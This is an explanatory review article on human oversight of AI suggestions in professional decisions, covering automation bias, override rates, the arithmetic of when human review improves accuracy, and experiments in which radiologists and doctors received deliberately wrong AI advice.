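# Human oversight of AI suggestions in professional decisions: automation bias and the right to override

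## What oversight, automation bias and override mean

Human oversight of AI suggestions means that software gives a professional a score, warning or recommendation, but the professional makes the decision and may depart from the suggestion. Some doctors, judges, police officers, welfare caseworkers and recruiters already work this way. Lawmakers and employers treat this as a safeguard because they expect the professional to notice when the software is wrong. Whether it works depends on how many wrong suggestions professionals catch and how many right ones they reject.

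In breast cancer screening, for example, PRISM, a randomised trial in the United States, compares mammogram reading with and without AI. According to the trial record in BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, a radiologist in the AI arm who opens an exam first sees a one-page standard report on its overall risk. The radiologist reads the images and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. The universities leading the trial hope for more accurate readings and fewer needless callbacks, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*.

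This type of software is called a decision support system. A radiologist overrides the AI's suggestion by recalling a woman it rated low-risk or clearing one it rated high-risk. The override rate is the share of suggestions that professionals override.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The EDPS calls oversight effective only if the person's involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions more reliable. The arithmetic below shows that a diligent reviewer with full authority can still fail to meet that standard.

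### Suggesting and deciding, before and after

In some systems, AI decides certain cases alone, so a professional has no suggestion to override. A trial of 31,301 women tested a strategy in which AI picks out low-risk breast screening exams and no radiologist reads them. The strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the investigators described the workflow as partially autonomous. The AI's rating is final for the exams it sets aside, and a radiologist still decides the rest.

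A tool meant to support decisions can in effect make them. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's rating. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the system is deciding, and to design their oversight accordingly. Data protection law uses a narrower term, "solely automated decision", for a decision made without meaningful human involvement.

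It also matters when reviewers see the AI's opinion. A radiologist in PRISM sees the AI report before deciding. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, which reversed the order. Two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's opinion, so they could not rely on it. If they decided against recall but the AI favoured it, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's regions of interest on the screen, and could therefore rely on the AI.

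The EDPS regards review before an output takes effect as the most consequential, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. Later review may come too late for the person affected. If police arrest someone based on a system's match and release them after an officer checks it, that person has still spent time under arrest. But later review can draw on facts that nobody had at the time, such as a cancer that appeared between two screenings.

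### Automation bias and the errors it causes

The term automation bias comes from cockpit research in the 1990s. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids that sometimes failed. They used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow an automated suggestion, or assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert, instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves. Researchers studying medicine, public administration and hiring have since adopted the term, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on recruitment, still uses the cockpit definition.

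Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, divides the errors into two types. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion without checking it against other information or despite contrary signs. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A radiologist makes a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because the AI report rated her high-risk, although the images look normal. Overlooking a visible tumour because the report rated the exam low-risk is an omission error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both types among participants using prescribing software, who acted on false alerts and missed dangerous prescriptions when no alert appeared.

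An omission counts as automation bias only if the person would have noticed the problem unaided, since people also overlook things without computers. Skitka tested this with 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that prompted them about events on their instruments, and half had only the instruments. On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the other instruments were always accurate. The comparison shows that an aid can cause people to miss what they would otherwise have seen, but the sizes of these effects may not carry over to professionals because the participants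 were students at a desktop simulator.

Complacency, a related but separate idea, means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that it occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. A radiologist can be complacent for months without making a mistake if the AI happens to be right, because too little checking leads to commission and omission errors only when the system fails.

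More recent research on AI mostly uses the term reliance. Over-reliance is accepting wrong suggestions, under-reliance is rejecting right ones, and appropriate reliance is accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and they firmly distinguish reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is what people do in each case. A caseworker may distrust a system and still have to use it, and a high trust score does not show whether a caseworker can tell the system's good advice from its bad.

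Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance on AI by outcomes. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the AI predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second, though nothing in the files distinguished the cases. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the person deferred when the AI had the better expected chance of being right. That seems a fairer test of an individual professional, who can act only on what is knowable at the time. Outcomes are still the practical measure of a whole review process, because over many cases they show whether reviewers improve decisions.

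Reliance is also hard to measure from workplace records. If a radiologist's decision matches the AI's suggestion of "no recall", the radiologist may have reached that view alone or may have gone along with the AI. Many experimenters therefore ask for a judgment before they show the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected an initial judgment in some form. Ordinary work often doesn't include one, and most of the experiments used lay participants, so their results need care when applied to professionals.

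### The power to override and the right to contest

Override belongs to the professional, whereas contestability is the affected person's ability to challenge the decision and have it reconsidered by someone who can change it. Policy documents often list both as human safeguards, but one can fail without the other.

A right to override can fail because of conditions inside the organisation. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the classification, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Staff elsewhere may avoid overriding a suggestion because they expect to be blamed if it later proves right.

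Contest can fail even where the professional is free and conscientious. People do not always know that an automated system played a part in their case, and without an explanation they have little to argue against. Some errors also give them no reason to object. A jobseeker who receives less support than expected has a reason to complain, but a woman with a missed tumour receives an ordinary all-clear, and nothing prompts her to object until symptoms appear. Contest is therefore a weak remedy for such omission errors, and the professional has to catch them. It is stronger where the affected person knows something that is missing from the file, such as a recent change in income.

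### When review raises accuracy

Suppose that an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, such as recall or no recall. A reviewer checks every suggestion. The reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 errors but also wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct suggestions. Every case then falls under one of four outcomes:

| | Suggestion right (900) | Suggestion wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
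| Reviewer accepts | 855 right decisions | 60 wrong decisions (over-reliance) |
| Reviewer overrides | 45 wrong decisions (under-reliance) | 40 right decisions |

Together the AI and the reviewer get 855 + 40 = 895 cases right, five fewer than the AI alone. The reviewer overrides 85 suggestions, an override rate of 8.5%.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general algebra. The AI's own score consists of the correct suggestions that the reviewer accepts plus the correct ones that the reviewer spoils. The final score consists of the correct suggestions that the reviewer accepts plus the errors that the reviewer corrects. Subtracting one from the other leaves

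change in accuracy = (errors corrected − correct suggestions spoiled) ÷ number of cases.

Human review raises accuracy only if reviewers correct more wrong suggestions than they overturn correct ones. With two possible answers, this means more than half of all overrides must be right. In the example, 40 of 85 overrides (47%) are right, so review lowers accuracy.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are right, *d* the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right suggestions that the reviewer spoils. Review helps if *d*(1 − *p*) is greater than *fp*, or equivalently if *d*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). The reviewer above corrects 40% of wrong suggestions and spoils 5% of right ones, so *d*/*f* is 8. For review to help, this ratio must exceed 9 if the AI is right 90% of the time, and 99 if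 it is right 99% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the ratio only has to exceed 4, and in 1,000 cases the same reviewer would correct 80 wrong suggestions and spoil 40 right ones. These figures assume that the reviewer behaves the same way however accurate the AI is, but Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on highly accurate systems and under-rely on less accurate ones.

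An override rate alone usually doesn't show whether review improves the results. With 85 overrides in 1,000 cases, the final score can range from 815, if every override spoils a correct suggestion, to 985, if every one corrects an error. Overriding 85 cases at random would give 832 on average. The reviewer in the example is therefore far better than chance at spotting errors, but still leaves the results slightly worse than no review. A very high override rate does show that review makes the results worse. This AI makes only 100 errors, so a reviewer who overrides more than 200 suggestions must spoil more than 100 correct ones. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for any level of AI accuracy.

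It also matters whether people using an aid are compared with people working without it or with the aid alone. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid handled 88.67 of 100 events correctly on average, about five more than the 83.68 for students without it, so the aid helped them despite the errors it caused. But the aid itself was right on 88 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88, and the students added less than one event to that score on average. A hospital needs the first comparison to learn whether AI helps its radiologists, and the second to learn whether the radiologists are working as a safeguard.

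When a decision has more than two possible answers, a person can spot an AI's error and still choose a wrong answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can tell perfectly when an AI is wrong, on a task with 1,000 possible labels. The AI is right 10% of the time, and the two people working alone are right 80% and 50% of the time. Each accepts the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise solves the problem unaided, which raises their accuracy to 82% and 55%. For such tasks, an override counts as correcting an error only if the person's own answer is right.

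Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but they seldom do equal harm. A missed cancer usually does more harm than a needless recall. An evaluation can account for this by multiplying each corrected error by the harm it would have done and each spoiled suggestion by the harm that follows, then comparing the totals. If the 40 corrections in the example are all cancers that the AI missed and the 45 spoiled suggestions are all needless recalls, review is worthwhile when a missed cancer does more than 1.125 times the harm of a needless recall, which few people would dispute. If the reviewer instead prevents 40 needless recalls and dismisses 45 cancers that the AI had found, the accuracy and override rate are still 89.5% and 8.5%, but the women would have been much safer without the review.

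## Why people accept automated suggestions

Human review raises accuracy only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, and a reviewer who accepts most wrong suggestions corrects few. Psychologists have several explanations for why people accept wrong suggestions. More than one may apply to the same decision, but each predicts errors in different circumstances.

| Explanation | What happens | What to expect if it is right |
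|---|---|---|
| Mental shortcut | The person uses the suggestion in place of a search for evidence | Errors largely disappear when the contrary evidence is as easy to see as the suggestion |
| Attention | The person attends to other tasks and leaves this one to the system | Errors rise with the number of competing tasks |
| Excessive trust | The person thinks the system more capable than it is | Errors persist even after the person has seen contrary evidence |
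| Anchoring | The first number the person sees pulls their own estimate towards it | Estimates drift towards the suggestion, whoever or whatever made it |
| Shared responsibility | The person treats the system as a colleague who shares the work and the blame | People who feel personally answerable check more and make fewer errors |

### The cockpit experiments

This research began in flight simulators, where experimenters could make an aid fail on purpose and record what the crew did. In a 1992 study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated engine fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist.

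In later trials, pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. When the warning system falsely indicated a fire, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Professionals' own accounts are therefore weak evidence of how carefully they check a system.

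In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, those who had an automated aid missed events and followed its wrong instructions, even though everything they needed was on one screen: a target to track with a joystick, a map, a set of gauges and the aid's messages. Only one of these students resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

### Failing to look

People may follow a computer's wrong instruction because they never check the other evidence, or because they check it but give it less weight. Skitka ran three further studies to distinguish these explanations. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying an aircraft, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of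 the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Two similar studies, about a car and a nuclear reactor, also gave averages close to zero. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had failed to look at the gauges, since students who had both readings in front of them did not discount the gauges.

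These results support the idea of a mental shortcut, but they come from hypothetical decisions in which the students knew how reliable each source was, which a caseworker rarely knows. The students also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the aircraft study, the most common individual scores were −0.33 and 0.33, so some students favoured the gauges and others the computer, even though they could see all the evidence.

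The car and reactor studies revealed another reason for commission errors, a preference for action over inaction. In half of the reactor stories the computer indicated a shutdown while the gauges looked normal, and in the other half the gauges indicated a shutdown while the computer did not. Students leaned towards the computer when it indicated a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when they did so (−0.38). The aids in the earlier simulator experiments had also usually recommended an action, so some of the errors there may have come from this preference rather than from anything specific to automation. Similarly, a radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because the AI rated her high-risk may simply be acting cautiously.

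### Attention and responsibility

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their limited attention. People move it from a task that the system seems to handle well to others that need it more. This fits a cockpit, where several tasks compete for attention at once. But Skitka's students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than students without it, and they reported putting in as much effort. If they had moved much attention from the gauges to the tracking task, their tracking should have improved.

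Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in computer-assisted interpretation of heart traces and in cancer detection from scans. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, suggests that the difficulty of checking an output may by itself contribute to the bias. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether factors such as inexperience, workload and time pressure have consistent effects.

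Sharing a task with a computer may also weaken a person's sense of responsibility for it. Something similar happens among people, who often try less hard in a group than they would alone. Psychologists call this social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. In the study of 80 students, those who felt that the computer aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both types. However, they reported this feeling after the task, so it may partly have been a way to explain how they had worked.

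If responsibility matters, adding a second person may not help. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who flew a flight simulator alone or in pairs. Both members of a pair had to monitor the instruments, although the co-pilot also had to solve arithmetic problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. An organisation that adds a second reviewer who sees the same AI suggestion should not assume that errors will halve.

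Mosier and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they looked back through their data, and careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable. Either way, a policy that names the professional as responsible for the decision may not make them feel accountable.

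### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that better automation can leave its human supervisor less able to cope when it fails. The paper was about industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and an operator stood by to take over. Designers automated what they could and left the operator with the tasks they had not worked out how to automate.

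Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who only monitors a plant may become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Yet an operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than running the plant normally. Bainbridge added that most supervisors of the time were former manual operators who still had skills from that work, skills that later generations could not be expected to acquire.

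Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a caseworker who must tick a box to confirm having reviewed a score could tick it without taking in the score.

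Oversight is even harder when a company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than a person does. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster, the supervisor cannot follow its steps and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training supervisors.

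The half-hour limit applies less well to professional decisions because it concerns continuous watching, whereas a radiologist or caseworker has a decision to make in every case. The argument about skill applies better, since a professional who routinely accepts suggestions gets less practice at the judgment needed to reject one. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reported a study suggesting that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. Doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI may face a similar loss.

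### When accepting without checking is rational

Checking takes time, and most suggestions from a good system are right. A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let *p* now stand for the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *d* for the chance that a check finds and corrects the error, *L* for the loss that an uncorrected error causes, and *c* for the cost of the check. Checking pays when

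*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong benefit decision takes 300 minutes to correct later, and a 10-minute check catches 80% of errors. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 300 = 12 minutes, so it is worth making. If only 2% are wrong, it saves 4.8 minutes, which is less than the check takes. The break-even error rate is about 4.2%. A caseworker who accepts every suggestion from the system with a 2% error rate lets through about 20 wrong decisions in 1,000 cases, but checking all 1,000 would take 10,000 minutes to save 4,800.

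This version assumes that checking never does harm. Suppose instead that the reviewer also overturns 1% of correct suggestions, and that each of these mistakes loses 300 minutes too. At an error rate of 5%, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.01 × 300 = 2.85 minutes per case. The net saving falls from 12 minutes to 9.15, which is less than the time the check takes. Lost skill also reduces the saving. If a reviewer who is out of practice catches 50% of errors instead of 80%, the saving is only 7.5 minutes, even if they overturn no correct suggestions. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described can therefore make checking less worthwhile, which gives the reviewer less reason to practise.

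The result also depends on whose lost time is counted. If an error takes 300 minutes from the claimant and the agency but only 60 from the caseworker, the caseworker's expected saving from a check is 2.4 minutes. The agency would want the check, but the caseworker has a reason to skip it. In some jobs, following the system may even protect the professional. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider tools that predict reoffending particularly reliable but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Better knowledge of the tools' accuracy would not remove that incentive.

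Incentives may also explain some of the variation between experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The four that did not find it all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But the experts also knew more about their tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

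Whether an explanation helps also depends on how much effort checking takes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the calculation, a useful explanation lowers *c*. If a benefits system shows the payslip it used to find a claimant's income, the caseworker can check the figure in seconds. A two-minute check would be worthwhile even if only 1% of suggestions were wrong.

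Failing to check an automated suggestion is sometimes reasonable, and sometimes results from a workload the employer set. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call an error automation bias if the person could have reached the contrary evidence only with unreasonable effort. An organisation whose reviewers face this problem should reduce their workload or make the evidence easier to reach before blaming them.

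### Following advice against evidence in view

Jovchevski and colleagues link weak automation bias to a mental shortcut and strong automation bias to excessive trust. In the weak form, a person follows a system without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person checks, has the contrary evidence, and still accepts the wrong suggestion. The effort of checking cannot explain the strong form, because the person has already checked.

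Their clearest evidence for the strong form is an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which people played a game with strangers. Each participant looked at another player's past choices and judged whether that player would cooperate. Some then received advice to cooperate, labelled as coming from either an AI or an expert. Among participants who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, only 6% cooperated without advice. With advice from the AI, 44% cooperated, while advice from the expert had no significant effect. These participants had already judged the evidence for themselves, so a failure to look at it cannot explain the change. Anchoring cannot easily explain it either, because the expert's advice should then have had a similar effect. The difference points to trust in AI, although a game about cooperation shows little about how large the effect would be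 among professionals.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 cases, about 7% of the 560 estimates, as strong automation bias.

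Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, however unsure the person feels. They are responding to the objection that an unsure expert may reasonably defer to a system that has usually been right. In their example, a loan officer believes, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. The AI rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data contained too few people with this kind of income, but follows the rating anyway because the system has generally performed well.

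The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the system in that case. It is less convincing for the pathologists. Fok and Weld's objection to judging reliance by outcomes applies here, because an expert can defer for good reasons and still be unlucky. Deferring did harm in 38 of the 67 changes and good in 29, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study therefore shows that experts sometimes give up correct judgments for wrong advice, but not that they were unreasonable to do so.

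The simulator results are also hard to explain by excessive trust. The aid in Skitka's study was 94% reliable, both in flagging events and in giving correct instructions. Students on average estimated each figure at just over 81%, yet they followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Trust may still account for some of the differences between students, since those who believed that following the aid would make them more accurate made more errors. People can also trust a system too little. Jovchevski and colleagues note research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes reject its advice even though it outperforms human judgment. A professional may therefore rely on a system too much at first, then too little after a memorable failure.

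Of the explanations in the table, the mental shortcut has the most direct support in the cockpit research, because students' apparent preference for the computer disappeared when they had both readings in front of them. The shortcut does not explain the results for the game or the pathologists, where people had already formed a view. Trust better explains the game results. Anchoring may have contributed to the pathologists' changes, since the AI's percentage could pull their estimates towards it, but the number of changed answers does not show whether this happened or they deliberately deferred to the AI.

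### What fluent language-model advice may add

The aids in the cockpit experiments gave short warnings and instructions. A language model can add several paragraphs of well-written reasons, which could affect each part of the calculation. Readers may take good writing as a sign of accuracy and underestimate *p*. Plausible reasons for a wrong answer may make the error harder to spot, which lowers *d*, and a long text takes longer to check, which raises *c*. But a language model can also lower *c* by pointing to the passage in a file that supports its suggestion.

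*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on how language models handle claims about cause and effect, states that fluent explanations make a model's output seem more credible. It gives this as a reason to have other AI systems audit such output, not as its own finding. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who did knowledge work with fluent help from language models felt a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. A reviewer in that position might feel able to judge a suggestion without knowing enough to do so. But that research measured learning, not whether people caught wrong suggestions. A direct test would give professionals the same wrong suggestion in fluent and terse form and compare how often they correct it.

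An older experiment gives some reason to expect that explanations affect trust in automated aids. Dzindolet and colleagues, whose work Jovchevski and colleagues describe, told participants that an aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Participants who were also told why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more. The explanation seems to have reassured them, even though it gave them a reason to expect errors.

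## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

Researchers test whether doctors catch wrong suggestions by giving them cases with known answers and controlling or recording what the AI suggests. Only some of the suggestions are right, and the doctors do not know which.

Suppose doctors give the same wrong answer as the AI in 50 of 100 cases. If they would have given that answer in 30 of those cases anyway, the AI accounts for only 20 of the errors. Researchers can estimate the 30 by having the same doctors, or a separate group, judge the cases without AI. In another design, researchers give right advice to one group and wrong advice to the other. This shows how much the quality of the advice matters, but not whether doctors with wrong advice do worse than doctors with none.

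Some counts of automation bias include errors that people would have made without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with doctors training in breast imaging. It counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

*Stuck on Suggestions* cites a meta-analysis of older systems that advised clinicians on tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs. In that analysis, wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. The newer experiments test AI that reads images and language models that suggest diagnoses.

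### Wrong categories for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. There was no AI, and the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

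The radiologists' experience with mammograms, which Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives in months, ranged widely:

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
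| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch called the effect on highly experienced radiologists surprising.

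Confidence may explain part of the difference. Inexperienced radiologists typically rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. They also followed suggestions that were too high more strongly, scoring 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

Review improves on the suggestions alone if *d*/*f*, the share of wrong suggestions corrected divided by the share of right ones spoiled, exceeds the ratio of right to wrong suggestions. In the last 40 mammograms, 28 suggestions were right and 12 were wrong, a ratio of 2.33. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% and spoiled 17.7%, so their *d*/*f* was 2.57. The inexperienced ones corrected 19.8% and spoiled 20.3%, so theirs was 0.98. At these rates, the very experienced radiologists would get about 71% of the 40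 mammograms right and the inexperienced ones about 62%, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone. Some of the mistakes might not affect a woman's care, however, because BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 both mean benign findings.

Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but this gap overstates the harm from wrong suggestions if right ones also helped. For example, if the radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions would have added 20 points and wrong ones taken away 40. The true split is unknown because the radiologists did not read the mammograms unaided. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, which may not have been equally difficult.

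Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40 cases, and that no patient depended on the readings. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but gives no estimate of the effect in routine screening.

### Cancers that the AI does not mark

In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 radiologists from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they interpreted the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 10 to 100. The radiologists had a median of 14 years' experience.

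The researchers chose mammograms on which the tool was often wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly marked. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. These misses are omission errors in the strict sense, because the same readers had found many of these cancers unaided. The readers' eyes also came to rest slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

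When an AI tool wrongly marked normal mammograms, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool placed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the 10 readers wrongly flagged it without AI, but two did so with AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers, in which case the tool helped even though its marks were technically wrong.

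The researchers suggest that manufacturers set their tools to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But a tool that marks more regions slows its users. Readers took a median of 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

The comparison is stronger than the one in the study by Dratsch and colleagues because the same readers read the same mammograms in both rounds. However, the round with AI always came second, so anything else that changed over the six weeks could have contributed to the fall. The size of the fall is also uncertain because the study had only 14 missed cancers and 10 readers.

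Six radiologists at another centre received advice with less obvious errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Pesapane and colleagues shifted 30% of an AI's real recommendations for 200 mammograms by one BI-RADS category. When the radiologists saw the altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). Recording a decision first did little to protect them from these small errors, as they then changed it inappropriately towards the altered recommendation in 61 of 180 readings (34%).

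AI can still help radiologists overall when most of its advice is right. In an eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support than without it, RSNA reports.

### Diagnoses from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

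Three assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points, since the average also includes the three cases without errors. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the errors was probably larger still.

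In the trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent the errors. As Sánchez points out, this does not show that the training was useless, because no untrained doctors took part. No doctors worked without ChatGPT either, so the trial cannot show how they would have done with no advice.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In randomly selected consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the others, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctor, which made it possible to measure what doctors would have done without its advice. The assistant made some errors, none of them planted by the researchers.

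When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. About two-thirds of the matches would therefore probably have occurred without the assistant, since difficult cases can mislead a doctor and an AI in the same way. Counting every match as automation bias would have tripled the apparent effect. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09), so this study suggests over-reliance but does not establish it.

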